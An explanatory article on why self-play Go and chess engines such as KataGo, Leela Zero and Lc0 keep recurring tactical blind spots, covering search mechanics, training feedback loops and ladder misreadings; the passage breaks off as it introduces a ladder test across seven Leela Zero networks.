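# Tactical blind spots in open self-play Go and chess engines

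## How self-play engines choose moves

A self-play engine is a program that learns a board game mostly by playing against copies of itself. These engines play Go and chess far better than any human. Several of the strongest are open source, so anyone can run them and look for positions they get wrong. Players and researchers have found types of positions where the engines repeatedly make mistakes, sometimes ones that a club player would avoid. To understand these mistakes, readers need to know a little about how an engine chooses moves and how it learned to do so, as well as a few rules of Go.

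### Four open engines

The engines use a method that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2017. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, and its successor AlphaZero applied nearly the same procedure to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero lost none of 100 games to the chess engine Stockfish and won 60 of 100 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. DeepMind released neither the code nor the trained networks, so others began rebuilding them.

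Gian-Carlo Pascutto already had a Go program, Leela, when he read the AlphaGo Zero paper. He recounts (as gcp, in *Leela*) that he then worked out how much computing it would take to repeat the result and started a public project to do so, Leela Zero. By the estimate in the Leela Zero README, one ordinary machine would need about 1,700 years, so volunteers split the work by running self-play games on their own computers.

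Facebook AI Research built ELF OpenGo, which Tian and Zitnick announced in May 2018 in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*. The main training run used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to generate games, according to *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019).

David Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, created KataGo to get the same result with much less computing. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reported that after a week of training on about 30 GPUs, KataGo came close to the strength of the Leela Zero network LZ130, which he put at professional or possibly just-superhuman level. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020. By autumn 2026, that run had produced more than 106 million self-play games and 958 successive networks, according to KataGo's training site.

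According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, Stockfish co-author Gary Linscott created Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) by adapting Pascutto's Leela Zero to chess, and a team around Alexander Lyashuk soon rewrote the chess version. The project's *What is Lc0?* describes the program as only a shell that loads a network. The project's main "T" networks learn only from their own games, while others have trained additional networks on the records of those games.

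"KataGo" or "Leela" can mean hundreds of different players. The KataGo network b40c256-s11840935168 matters more than most for the study of errors. The first part of its name gives its size, 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked this network in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) and called it Latest. It was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments.

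### Policy, value and search

Each engine has a neural network that takes in a board position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for every legal move, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. The value estimates the game's result from that position. An engine can play on the policy alone by choosing the move with the highest probability, and modern networks do this surprisingly well, but the engine adds a tree search to play at full strength.

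The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each pass follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses that value to update a running average for every position on the path. At each branch, a formula balances moves that have averaged well so far against moves that the policy rates highly and that earlier passes have seldom tried. When the search reaches its limit, the engine normally plays the move it visited most often.

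One such pass through a position is called a visit. Researchers and users also use "rollout", "simulation" or "playout" to mean nearly the same thing. With a budget of 1,600 visits, the engine looks at roughly 1,600 continuations before it moves. That is very few by the standards of older chess programs, so the policy has to direct the visits well.

*On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) checked the chess engine Lc0 against tablebases, databases that hold the exact result of every position with few pieces. In one position, the queen move Qg1 wins and Qa1 only draws. The policy rated Qa1 slightly higher, at 0.107 against 0.097 for Qg1. But the value was 0.348 after Qg1 and 0.007 after Qa1, so Qg1 moved ahead in the search after only a few visits. The search would have had much less information to correct the policy's error if the value estimates had also been poor.

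### The training cycle

A new network starts with random settings and plays more or less random moves. It improves through a loop of playing, recording and training.

The current network plays both sides of a game and searches before every move. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 visits per move in this search. An engine that always played its top-ranked move would keep producing similar games, so training games include deliberate randomness. AlphaGo Zero chose early moves at random, with probability proportional to their visits, and switched to the most-visited move later in the game. The Leela Chess Zero project tells contributors to expect weaker play in training games than in test matches because the randomness produces new bad moves as well as new good ones.

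The program then saves a record for each move. In Leela Zero, each record contains the current board position and the seven before it, whose turn it is, and the share of visits that went to each of the 361 points and to passing. It ends with 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not.

Training adjusts the network to fit those records. The policy's probabilities move towards the recorded visit shares, and the value learns to predict the final result, 1 or −1. Imitating the search improves the policy because the search usually picks better moves than the policy alone. The next search then starts from better move probabilities and can improve on them again.

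Wu points out that the policy output learns from a whole distribution over moves at every turn, while the value output learns from only one independent, noisy result per game. Suppose an engine loses because a group of stones that looked safe was captured. Because the result records only the loss, the network may need many such games before training links the loss to that group rather than to something else on the board. Wu therefore had KataGo also predict the final owner of each point and the final score, which links the loss directly to the captured stones. He offered this explanation as an intuition without formal evidence, but in his experiments the extra targets made learning much more efficient.

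Finally, a new network replaces the current one in self-play, and the loop repeats. In AlphaGo Zero, the new network first had to win at least 55% of 400 games against the current one. AlphaZero dropped this test, but Wu's 2019 version of KataGo kept a similar one. ELF OpenGo's main run lasted about 16 days and produced about 20 million games.

In this basic form of the cycle, the network trains only on its own games, not on human games or textbook problems. It therefore learns about a kind of position only from games that happen to reach one.

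### Enough Go to follow the examples

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured.

A single Go stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines, not diagonally. With intersections labelled as on a chessboard, using letters for columns and numbers for rows, a lone white stone on c3 has liberties at b3, d3, c2 and c4. If Black occupies b3, c4 and d3, the stone has one liberty left, at c2, and is in atari. If Black also plays c2, the stone has no liberties and Black removes it from the board.

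If White moves first, a white stone on c2 prevents this. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along a line form a group, which shares its liberties and is captured or survives as a unit. The white pair on c3 and c2 has three liberties, b2, d2 and c1, and is out of immediate danger.

Black captures at c2, leaving c3 empty and surrounded by four black stones. If Black later adds b2, b4, d2 and d4, all eight stones connect around c3, which is an eye. The group then has thirteen liberties, twelve around the outside and one at c3. White can capture it only by filling the twelve outside points first, because a white stone on c3 would have no liberties, so that move works only when it takes Black's last liberty.

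If the black group had a second, separate eye, White could not capture it. A white stone played in one eye would have no liberties, while Black would still have a liberty in the other. Much of Go is therefore about whether a group can make two eyes, connect to a group that already has them, or capture its attackers before its own liberties run out. A player can see the answer at a glance for a group of eight stones, but has to count liberties and trace connections over a long distance when the group winds across half the board.

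The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules that ELF OpenGo used, players score one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White typically receives 7.5 extra points for moving second. Human players usually agree at the end on which stones are dead and remove them. KataGo's rules score the final board automatically, without such an agreement.

### What "superhuman" means

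In 2018, four professionals ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world each played five games against an early version of ELF OpenGo. The program had 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 visits, and the humans had unlimited time. ELF OpenGo won all 20 games. But when Tian and colleagues plotted its value estimates during eight of the games, they found sudden drops, which they attributed to weaknesses such as ladders (forced diagonal chases whose result depends on stones far ahead). The professionals gained the advantage at those moments but could not hold it.

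Wang and colleagues had to estimate KataGo's strength on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two ratings predicts the score between two players. Starting from ELF OpenGo's 20 straight wins, they used a chain of engine-against-engine results to place Latest among human professionals, the best of whom was then rated 3,845. With no search, Latest rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. It reached about 3,063 with 8 visits and about 4,500 with 512, and they estimated that superhuman play starts somewhere above 128 visits. These estimates are uncertain because 20 straight wins establish, at the usual 95% confidence, only a win rate above about 83%. The calculation also assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats the champion will also beat everyone the champion beats.

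In chess, Lc0 can be compared with human players through its results against other engines. Stockfish was already far stronger than human players when Lc0 beat it in the final of the TCEC engine championship in May 2019. Lc0 beat it there again in April 2020, by 52.5 to 47.5 according to Leela Chess Zero's own account. Lc0 no longer holds first place, and Stockfish's developers claim in the notes to their 2026 release that their engine consistently finishes first.

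These figures are all averages over the games played, and an average can hide a serious local fault. If an engine that scores 50% against an equal opponent has a flaw that comes up in one game in a thousand and always loses the game, its score falls to 49.95%. That is a drop of about a third of an Elo point, too small to detect in any rating list. An opponent who could steer every game towards the flaw might beat the same engine nearly every time. KataGo's own rating games are especially unlikely to reveal such a fault, since they only match KataGo networks with one another, and networks that share a weakness have no particular tendency to play towards it.

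Wang and colleagues describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. They trained an adversary, an agent meant only to beat one fixed opponent, and it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against Latest at 4,096 visits. The adversary also loses to amateurs, so strength was not transitive, at least against this kind of opponent.

### What counts as a blind spot

Wang and colleagues use the term "blind spots" for what their adversaries exploit. More exactly, a blind spot is an error that recurs on a recognisable kind of position and persists at search budgets that normally give very strong play. Every engine also makes ordinary misreadings, and three tests help distinguish them from blind spots.

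The error should recur when the rest of the board changes. A single wrong move may come from small chance errors in the network's estimates, as when two moves have almost equal values. If the engine keeps failing whenever a certain shape or threat appears, the problem is in how it evaluates that kind of position.

**It persists with more search.** Haque and colleagues describe an error that more search does correct. In one endgame, the strongest snapshot of Lc0's T60 networks up to May 2021 chose the king move Kc3, which draws, although Kd3 and Kd5 both win. Policy and value were both wrong, and Kc3 still looked best after 6,000 visits, but by about 12,000 the search had switched to Kd3. That many visits would take about 15 seconds in Lc0's own test matches, where 800 take around a second. Latest, by comparison, lost 82% of games to the adversary with one million visits per move, and still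 lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million, which takes over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. Extra search helps Latest too, but far too slowly to be a practical cure, so the difference between the two cases is one of degree.

An engine's mistake counts as a blind spot only if a much weaker player can see the right answer. Without this test, almost any mistake would qualify, since no engine plays perfectly. The test also makes blind spots easier to verify. Nobody has a tablebase for a full Go board, so when a superhuman engine and a human disagree about a subtle position, the engine is usually the better guide. But when the engine lets a huge group die that an amateur would have saved, the rest of the game shows who was right.

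Chess has a milder possible blind spot. According to the Leela Chess Zero project's own wiki, the engine misses tactics that are relatively shallow for a program of its strength, including combinations only a few moves deep. These errors recur, and weaker players can often spot them, but whether they persist depends a good deal on the network and the number of search visits.

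## How a blind spot forms in training and survives search

Training can correct the network's errors, and search can override the network when it is wrong. Blind spots survive both, largely because the policy determines which moves the engine examines. When the policy gives a move a very low probability, the engine rarely examines it and so gathers hardly any evidence that could raise that probability.

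### Errors that both copies share

Suppose White can capture a large black group with the right sequence of moves, but the current network rates the group as safe and gives White's first move a tiny probability. In self-play this network plays both colours. White plays elsewhere because its search hardly examines the capture, and Black does not defend because its search finds no threat. The group survives to the end and Black wins. The training program then labels every recorded position of the game as a win for Black, including those where White could have killed the group.

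*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes the value output as an estimate of the expected result under the engine's current policy. The group survives under that policy, so that label is accurate, and the network learns to predict its own games correctly. The prediction fails only against an opponent who plays the capture.

In February 2021, David Wu, posting as lightvector in *Opening study with KataGo*, argued that self-play could work even for an engine that plays with no randomness, as long as its training positions vary enough. In his account, a network in training receives a stream of positions, each labeled as a win or loss, and nothing in the stream shows whether a different move would have changed the result. Blind spots can form where the positions don't vary enough.

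Some shared errors correct themselves. If White finds the capture by chance in one game out of a thousand, White wins from a position that the network rated as lost, and training makes both policy and value more accurate. In *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), a thread on the Go forum Life in 19x19, Bill Spight suggested that Leela Zero kept misreading ladders because of "mutual blindness", meaning that neither copy can tell whether the ladder works, so neither plays it out. Another user, moha, replied that the side that is behind has a reason to gamble on an unclear ladder, so some should still appear in the games. Both can be right, because how fast an error disappears depends on how often one copy happens to play the moves that expose it.

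### Positions that games rarely reach

Strong players avoid bad moves, so records of their games contain few bad moves and few examples of how to punish them. But the search constantly has to work out what happens if either side plays one.

In *SL vs RL*, an April 2019 thread on a chess programming forum, Whittington described a small program of his that learned from records of existing games. In some positions, Black checked with a queen that White could simply take. The policy assigned ordinary probabilities, such as 0.25 and 0.12, to White's king moves, but only about 0.005 to the winning capture. According to Whittington, sensible games almost never contain this blunder, so the policy had no examples of the capture to learn from. The search then hardly explored the capture, so it rated the queen check as excellent for Black.

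Rémi Coulom, a pioneer of Monte Carlo tree search, answered that self-play has the same problem. He wrote that networks quickly forget the weak moves of early self-play and then learn only from games between strong players, although the search often needs to refute moves that no strong player would make. Early games had dropped out of the training data by the end of KataGo's 2019 run, when Wu's training program was sampling from about the latest 22 million of the 241 million positions the run had produced.

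Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit method starts many self-play games from an archive of earlier positions instead of the usual opening position. One version archives positions reached in games, and another archives positions the search examined, including those no game reached. In Connect Four and 9-by-9 Go, Go-Exploit learned more from the same amount of training than standard AlphaZero did and beat it in head-to-head matches. This fits the view that ordinary self-play leaves useful positions unexplored, but the evidence is indirect because Trudeau and Bowling measured overall strength in small games and did not look for blind spots.

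### How the policy reinforces itself

In early 2019 a Leela Zero contributor analysed another problem in issue 2230 on the project's GitHub page. Users of the Life in 19x19 forum discussed it in a thread Spight had started, *Confirmation bias in neural nets?* (2019). One user, yoyoma, summarised the problem as positive feedback that can fix a network on certain moves and make it ignore the alternatives.

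Training forms a loop because the policy guides the search visits that it later learns to imitate. Wu notes that if all moves have the same value, search distributes visits roughly in proportion to the policy. Training on those visit counts then teaches the network the policy it already has and corrects nothing.

The training loop can make a very unlikely move even less likely, no matter how good it is. With 800 visits and a prior of 0.0003, a move's proportional share is about a quarter of one visit. Most searches therefore give it no visits and never evaluate it, and training on those zero counts lowers its probability further.

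In the 2019 thread, moha described the same pattern, in which the engine keeps choosing the better of two familiar moves, reinforcing that choice, and never searches a third. moha thought that giving the neglected moves a few visits would fix this with little extra computation, and that developers were wrong to assume that training games need the engine's strongest settings.

### What noise and random openings add

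AlphaZero-style training already has a mechanism for this. Before each search it adds noise to the policy at the root, the position actually on the board. Wu's 2019 version of KataGo used

P = 0.75 · P_raw + 0.25 · η

where P_raw is the network's own probability for a move and η is that move's share of a random draw. The draw comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of probabilities that add up to 1. With KataGo's setting of 0.03 per move on a full-sized board, most moves get almost nothing from the noise and a few get a lot. By this formula, a given neglected move rises above 1% in roughly one search in fifty. If the position is common in self-play, that is often enough to matter.

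But the noise acts only at the root. If a decision depends on a refutation three moves later, the search relies on the plain policy to find it. Even at the root, the search could abandon a good move that the noise had promoted if its first evaluation was poor, as Wu saw in informal tests. KataGo therefore guarantees a minimum of √(2PN) visits to any root move that has received at least one, where P is the move's policy probability and N is the total number of visits so far. For a move at 1% in a search of 600 visits, the minimum is between three and four.

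KataGo then deletes these extra visits from the training record unless the search has come to favour the move. Most moves tried because of the noise are bad, and without the deletion the policy would learn to imitate them. But the deletion also removes a sound refutation if the search needs twenty visits to recognise it and gives it fewer. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, which proposes replacing several of AlphaZero's mechanisms, argues more generally that adding Dirichlet noise does not guarantee an improved policy.

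Randomness in the moves actually played also helps. AlphaZero confines it to the early moves, but KataGo samples its moves throughout the game, in proportion to each move's visits raised to the power 1/T, where T falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as the game goes on. At 0.2 the power is 5, so a move with a tenth of the visits of the most-visited move is played one hundred-thousandth as often. Trudeau and Bowling explain that more randomness would reach more positions, but the engine would be learning from weaker play.

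Wu also varied the openings. On a full-sized board, KataGo played the first 14 or so moves, on average, from its raw policy without search. In 5% of games, it made an unusual early move by drawing three to ten moves at random and playing the one the network rated best. In 2.5% of positions, it branched off to try an alternative move, occasionally a completely random one, and recorded the reply a full search chose. Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing amateur games, where both sides make mistakes that strong engines never would. He expected little effect on its strength.

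These measures readily produce single odd moves but rarely produce shapes that need several of them. If a shape requires five particular moves, and the engine plays each one independently 1% of the time, the shape appears in one game out of ten billion. Ten billion games is nearly a hundred times as many as KataGo's public run has produced. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) lists playing a very high number of games as a way to improve coverage, but no realistic number is high enough for a shape like this.

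More selective methods can still miss blind spots. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) starts half of its training games from archived positions, usually favouring those where the search substantially corrected the network's value. This finds errors that the search already detects, but a position that both the network and the search misjudge does not stand out.

### Should self-play remove its own errors?

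One participant in the 2019 thread objected that over millions of games, self-play ought to exploit any bad habit and so remove it. Game theory supports this for idealised versions of self-play, which Wang and colleagues note provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. One such version is fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. An equilibrium strategy in Go would be unexploitable, meaning that no opponent, however specialised, could get more from it than perfect play allows.

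Real training breaks several of the assumptions behind this result. The engine improves in small steps from its current play instead of computing a best response, so it can miss a refutation that looks nothing like its usual moves. It plays against its latest version, not an average of all earlier ones, and the training window discards old games. The network has a limited number of parameters and must generalise from the positions it has seen, whereas in the theory a player can adjust its strategy freely in every position. Finally, the result describes convergence in the long run, while real training stops after a finite number of games.

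Forgetting old opponents does the most damage in games where strategies beat each other in a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who only learns to beat the latest opponent goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. So forgetting is a bigger problem in Go if strong players form cycles like this.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles mostly disappear among strong strategies. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the number of cycles among strategies of similar skill. Real games are wide in the middle and narrow towards the highest skill levels, where results depend almost entirely on skill. The researchers also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. The proof relies on players signalling to each other through their early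 moves, which lets strategies recognise one another and win or lose on purpose to form the cycle. But strategies that behave like this are weak, and the researchers place them in the wide middle.

Czarnecki and colleagues found the predicted shape in samples of strategies from nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found it in games from two online chess servers, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

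The adversary that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is hard to fit into this picture. In the simplified model that Czarnecki and colleagues use for their theorems, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a cycle cannot cross layers. KataGo beats amateurs, which completes a cycle, so all three would have to share a layer even though KataGo is far stronger than the other two in ordinary play.

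The theory proposed by Czarnecki and colleagues is a poor reason to expect plain self-play to remove every serious error. Their model predicts that cycles shrink as play approaches the equilibrium, but an engine can be far stronger than any human and still be a long way from perfect play. The chess and Xiangqi data come from people trying to win ordinary games, so they are unlikely to contain a strategy designed to beat one particular engine. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can settle on highly exploitable strategies, and they suspect that cycles affect learning algorithms more than humans. They also note that naive self-play can struggle with even simple cycles, and they recommend training against a varied population of opponents.

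### How the search divides its visits

Once training is over, only the search can make up for a bad policy. At each position in the tree, it gives every legal move a score and follows the move with the highest:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

- Q is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move, from the point of view of the player choosing.
- P is the move's prior, its probability according to the policy.
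- N is the number of visits so far to the position where the choice arises.
- n is the number of those visits that followed this move.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Wu's 2019 KataGo used 1.1.

The second term is an exploration bonus. It grows slowly as the position receives visits and shrinks each time the search tries the move. An untried move has no average yet, so the program has to assign it a Q. KataGo subtracts up to 0.2 from the current position's average. The deduction is closer to that limit once the search has tried the moves that hold most of the policy's probability.

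Take a position with two relevant moves, and let Q run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The favoured move has Q = 0.60 and P = 0.90. The other move is a refutation that wins the game, but its prior is 0.0003 and its assumed initial Q is 0.40. Let c be 1.5. Until the refutation gets its first visit, its n is 0 and the favoured move has nearly all the visits, so the scores are

favoured move: 0.60 + 1.5 × 0.90 × √N / (1 + N) ≈ 0.60 + 1.35/√N

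refutation: 0.40 + 1.5 × 0.0003 × √N = 0.40 + 0.00045√N

| Visits to the position (N) | Favoured move | Refutation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.634 | 0.418 |
| 10,000 | 0.613 | 0.445 |
| 100,000 | 0.604 | 0.542 |
| 203,500 | 0.603 | 0.603 |

The search first tries the refutation after about 200,000 visits. With ELF OpenGo's training budget of 1,600 visits, it would stop long before then.

The prior strongly affects when a move is first visited, because the bonus grows only with the square root of N. With a prior of 0.003, the first visit would come after about 2,500 visits, and with 0.03, after fewer than 70. Whittington patched his chess program by adding 0.005 to every prior, which in this example would bring the first visit forward to about 940. This addition is tolerable in chess because a position typically has only a few dozen legal moves. On an empty Go board, it would add a total of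 1.8 to probabilities that sum to 1, and the search would waste most of its effort on pointless moves.

If the network evaluates the position after the refutation correctly, say at 0.95, the first visit raises the move's Q sharply and the search returns to it immediately. If the network misjudges that position too and gives it 0.40, the second visit has to wait until N reaches about 800,000. A poor policy alone delays the discovery, but when the value is also wrong, finding the move can take more visits than any practical search allows. The next section describes a ladder that went unnoticed even after 1.3 million visits.

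The example also makes the engine look better than it is, because N counts visits to the position where the choice arises. If the refutation is the opponent's reply several moves into a line, only a fraction of the total visits get that far. Once the search finds the refutation, the new result is averaged with many earlier, mistaken evaluations, so the engine takes longer to switch to a different move.

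Exploring more moves leaves less of the search for reading deeply. Uberdude pointed out in the 2019 thread that engines miss surprising replies just one move ahead because they explore too little, while reading a ladder requires a narrow search that goes a long way down one line. Kirkpatrick (2019), in *Fixing Leela's tactics*, proposed that Lc0 should give more visits to forcing lines. He argued that these lines are no more likely than others to be good, but that the search can quickly find out whether they are because there are so few possible replies.

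### Locating the fault

When an engine misses a move, testers want to know whether the policy, the value estimate or the search caused the miss. They usually check the network first, then the search.

A tester first checks the raw policy and value, before any search. If the policy gives the right move a reasonable probability and the value after that move is also right, the tester suspects the search. If that probability, called the prior, is tiny, the tester runs a normal search and counts how many visits the move received. Analysis programs commonly show these figures. The teacher mode of AutoGo, an online Go program, can display the prior, the raw value, the value after search and how deeply the search followed each top move.

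The tester then plays the right move and starts a new search from the resulting position, so the move's low prior no longer matters. If the evaluation quickly corrects itself, the engine could evaluate the position but its earlier search had not explored it. If the evaluation stays wrong, the value estimate is also at fault. The tester can continue along the winning line until the evaluation is correct, which shows roughly how far ahead the problem lies.

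Changing one stone in a position helps identify what causes an engine's error. If moving a distant stone changes the correct answer but not the engine's evaluation, the engine is missing that stone's effect. If adding one stone corrects the error, the feature it removed is a likely cause. Wang and colleagues studied KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which decided whether the ring was closed.

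Comparing networks and engines shows how general a fault is. An error in a single network may be an accident of its training, while one that appears in several independent engines more likely comes from something they share. In May 2018, Lc0 testers found a position where White could simply take a queen but the engine did not. According to *Lczero stalled in progress?*, they traced the error to network 242 by testing earlier versions. The engine found the capture when given only the current position, but missed it when also given the preceding moves. The move history was therefore affecting the network's output, which testing the position alone would not have revealed.

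### KataGo against an exact solver

All of these checks require the tester to know the right move. In most Go positions nobody can prove which move is right, but in some endgames a program can. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025), written for a 2024 conference, compared KataGo with an exact solver at the University of Alberta. The solver identifies stones and territory that are already safe, splits the rest of the board into independent local fights, evaluates each one and combines the results.

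Their hardest test was a set of 22 endgame problems by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White can win by half a point with perfect play. They also used modified versions with clearer boundaries between the local fights, taken from Müller's earlier work. Further positions came from perfectly played continuations and from simplified versions of one problem, C.11. They tested KataGo v1.12.4 with a strong network, b18c384nbt-s5832081920, and a much weaker one, b6c96-s37368064. The table gives the percentage of positions in which KataGo chose a move that keeps the best result, averaged over five runs.

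| Test positions | Weak, policy only | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, policy only | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems (22) | 40.0 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| Modified problems (22) | 35.5 | 40.9 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Perfect continuations (126) | 78.4 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| Simplified C.11 positions (371) | 95.8 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The last two sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have several winning moves. Husna and Müller also had KataGo's strong network play matches against the solver at 500 visits a move. KataGo kept the win in 90.8% of games from the perfect continuations and in every game from the simplified C.11 positions.

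They then doubled the number of visits ten times, to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the two hard sets even at the maximum. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. In the modified version of C.11, it began to choose the winning move P9 after about 1,600 visits, but in a longer search it switched to C5, which loses. The network had given high win rates to both winning and losing moves, so the search could not reliably distinguish them.

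KataGo failed differently on Problem C.3. Only K1 wins, but KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning. As the search progressed, it shifted from J13, which had a high prior, to F11, which had a low one. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to F11, which also loses. The search overcame the policy, but inaccurate values led it to another wrong move. Husna and Müller note that Haque and colleagues had found similar cases in Lc0, where the raw policy preferred the correct move and a small search changed it to a wrong one.

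The hard problems are decided by half a point and few amateurs would solve them, so most of these errors are not blind spots in the sense used here. The closest candidates are some simpler endgames with long corridors of similar value, where KataGo often chose a simple capture worth slightly less than the best move. Still, the study shows, using problems with proven answers, that extra visits can make a move choice worse when the value estimates cannot separate winning moves from losing ones.

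### Three candidate causes

One explanation, which follows from the coverage argument, is that blind spots form because the relevant positions are rare in the training data. Wu leaned partly towards this view in 2019, writing in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* that blind spots and errors in large fights probably reflected insufficient exploration, along with a wider lack of robustness in learned models. If he was right, adding games that contain such positions should improve the engine's judgement of them, including variants absent from those games.

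Network design could also be responsible, since some facts may be hard for the network to compute however many examples it trains on. KataGo's 2019 networks were convolutional, so each layer combined information from neighbouring points. In the smallest, with six blocks, information could travel at most 14 points this way, and opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. The 20-block version could reach 42, but a winding group can be longer than that. Wu added global pooling, which supplies averages and maximums from the whole board, because he considered such context hard or impossible to obtain from convolution alone. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* cites positions in which Leela Zero could not detect that a large group was in atari. If the design is at fault, errors should become more common as groups grow, and a different network or an extra input should help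 more than more games of the usual kind.

The remaining possible cause is how the search allocates its visits. If so, the network should evaluate the position correctly once the tester plays the neglected move, and changing the selection formula should help without retraining.

These causes can act together. For instance, a tactic that is rare in the training data gets a low prior, so the search rarely explores it. Fixing a blind spot with extra examples doesn't prove that a lack of data caused it, because the examples may teach the network to work around a poor design.

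## Ladders that run across the board

In a ladder, one player puts a small group in atari, the group runs, and the two sides repeat this along a diagonal until the group reaches help or is captured. Novices learn ladders early, yet *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cites ELF OpenGo's frequent mistakes with them as an example of the flaws that remain after AlphaZero-style training. Anyone can easily check an engine's answer by playing out the moves.

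### A ladder move by move

The example below comes from a test that xela posted in *How LZ reads out ladders* on the Life in 19x19 forum in March 2020. The column letters skip I, as is usual in Go. At the start, Black has a stone on F4 with two liberties, F5 and G4.

1. White plays G4, which leaves the stone one liberty, at F5.
2. Black extends to F5. The two stones now have liberties at F6 and G5.
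3. White plays F6, leaving only G5.
4. Black extends to G5 and again has two liberties, G6 and H5.
5. White plays H5, leaving only G6.

After four more moves (G6, G7, H6 and J6), the lower left of the board looks like this, with X for Black and O for White:

```
7  . . . . . . O . . .
6  . . . . . O X X O .
5  . . X O O X X O . .
4  . . X X O X O . . .
3  . . . O X O . . . .
2  . . . X X O . . . .
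1  . . . . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G H J K
```

Each black move raises the chain's liberties from one to two, and each white move cuts them back to one. Every four moves, the staircase climbs one row and shifts one column to the right. If no stone is in its path, it reaches the edge of the board, where extending no longer gains a second liberty, and White captures the whole chain.

Now suppose Black already has a stone on Q16, near the opposite corner. It has no effect for forty moves. Then Black's twenty-first extension, at Q15, connects to it, and the group has four liberties. White can no longer give atari and is left with two rows of weak stones. A black stone on G8, for instance, would put the white stones on G7 and H8 in atari at the same time, and White could save only one of them.

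The stone on Q16 is called a ladder breaker. If White had a stone on R16 instead, Black's extension to R15 would gain only one liberty, and White would capture on the next move. The area around F4 is the same in both cases, but White's first move at G4 is a serious mistake in the first and wins a stone in the second.

People seldom read all forty moves. In MikeKyle's thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn describes a "rule of six", by which players look for stones in a diagonal band six points wide along the ladder's path. They have to work out the details only when several stones lie in the band.

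### Why the network and the search both struggle

David Wu explained on the same forum that the network has trouble learning that a stone far away along a diagonal, with only empty space in between, could matter at all. Counting liberties is not the problem, since the groups in a ladder are small when it starts. moha suggested in MikeKyle's thread that a network could in principle judge a ladder without search, by finding the nearest stone on each of several neighbouring diagonals and comparing their colours and distances. But several layers would have to pass these intermediate results along, and moha guessed that this was close to the limit of what a network can learn through ordinary training.

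In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how much a network's design matters. They trained two ten-block networks on the same million human games. One used only convolutional blocks, as AlphaZero does. The other replaced three of them with transformer blocks, in which the calculation for each point on the board can directly use information from every other point. They then froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict, from the network's internal numbers, whether the group being chased in a ladder would escape.

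On 166,500 new ladders, the convolutional network's extra output was right 59.15% of the time and the mixed network's 80.01%. Ju and colleagues' collection was half escapes and half captures, but they counted an undecided output as wrong, so comparing 59% with a coin toss understates the convolutional network's performance. Ten convolutional blocks are enough for a signal to cross the board, so limited reach does not explain the errors. Both networks trained on the same games, so the gap must come from the design. The experiment gives less evidence about how much self-play data would have helped, and it measures what information a network contains, not which moves it would play.

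Search can play the ladder out to make up for this, but Wu pointed out that it has to do so again in other variations. When the search solves a ladder in one variation, the result stays in that branch of the tree, so it has to solve the same ladder from scratch in a variation where the players have exchanged two moves elsewhere. A human reads the ladder once, remembers the result and rereads it only when a move might have changed it. Wu wrote that nobody knew a good way to make a search guided by a neural network do the same.

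Each visit adds one new position, so the search needs at least 42 visits to follow the example ladder to Q15 if the network cannot judge it earlier. If the ladder matters in fifty variations, the search needs at least 2,100 visits, even if none go to side lines. That is more than the 1,600 per move that ELF OpenGo used in training. xela concluded that an engine able to solve a ladder already on the board within 20 visits may still blunder into one that arises a few moves later, because too few visits get that far.

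### Seven Leela Zero networks on two boards

xela wanted to know whether Leela Zero networks judged ladders from the position or had to read them. The test used seven networks from different stages of training, numbered 45, 57, 91, 116, 157, 173 and 258, which ranged in size from 5 to 40 blocks. It used two boards with the same lower left corner. On the first, White has stones at P17 and R16 in the upper right and the ladder works. On the second, Black has stones at Q16 and R17 and the ladder is broken.

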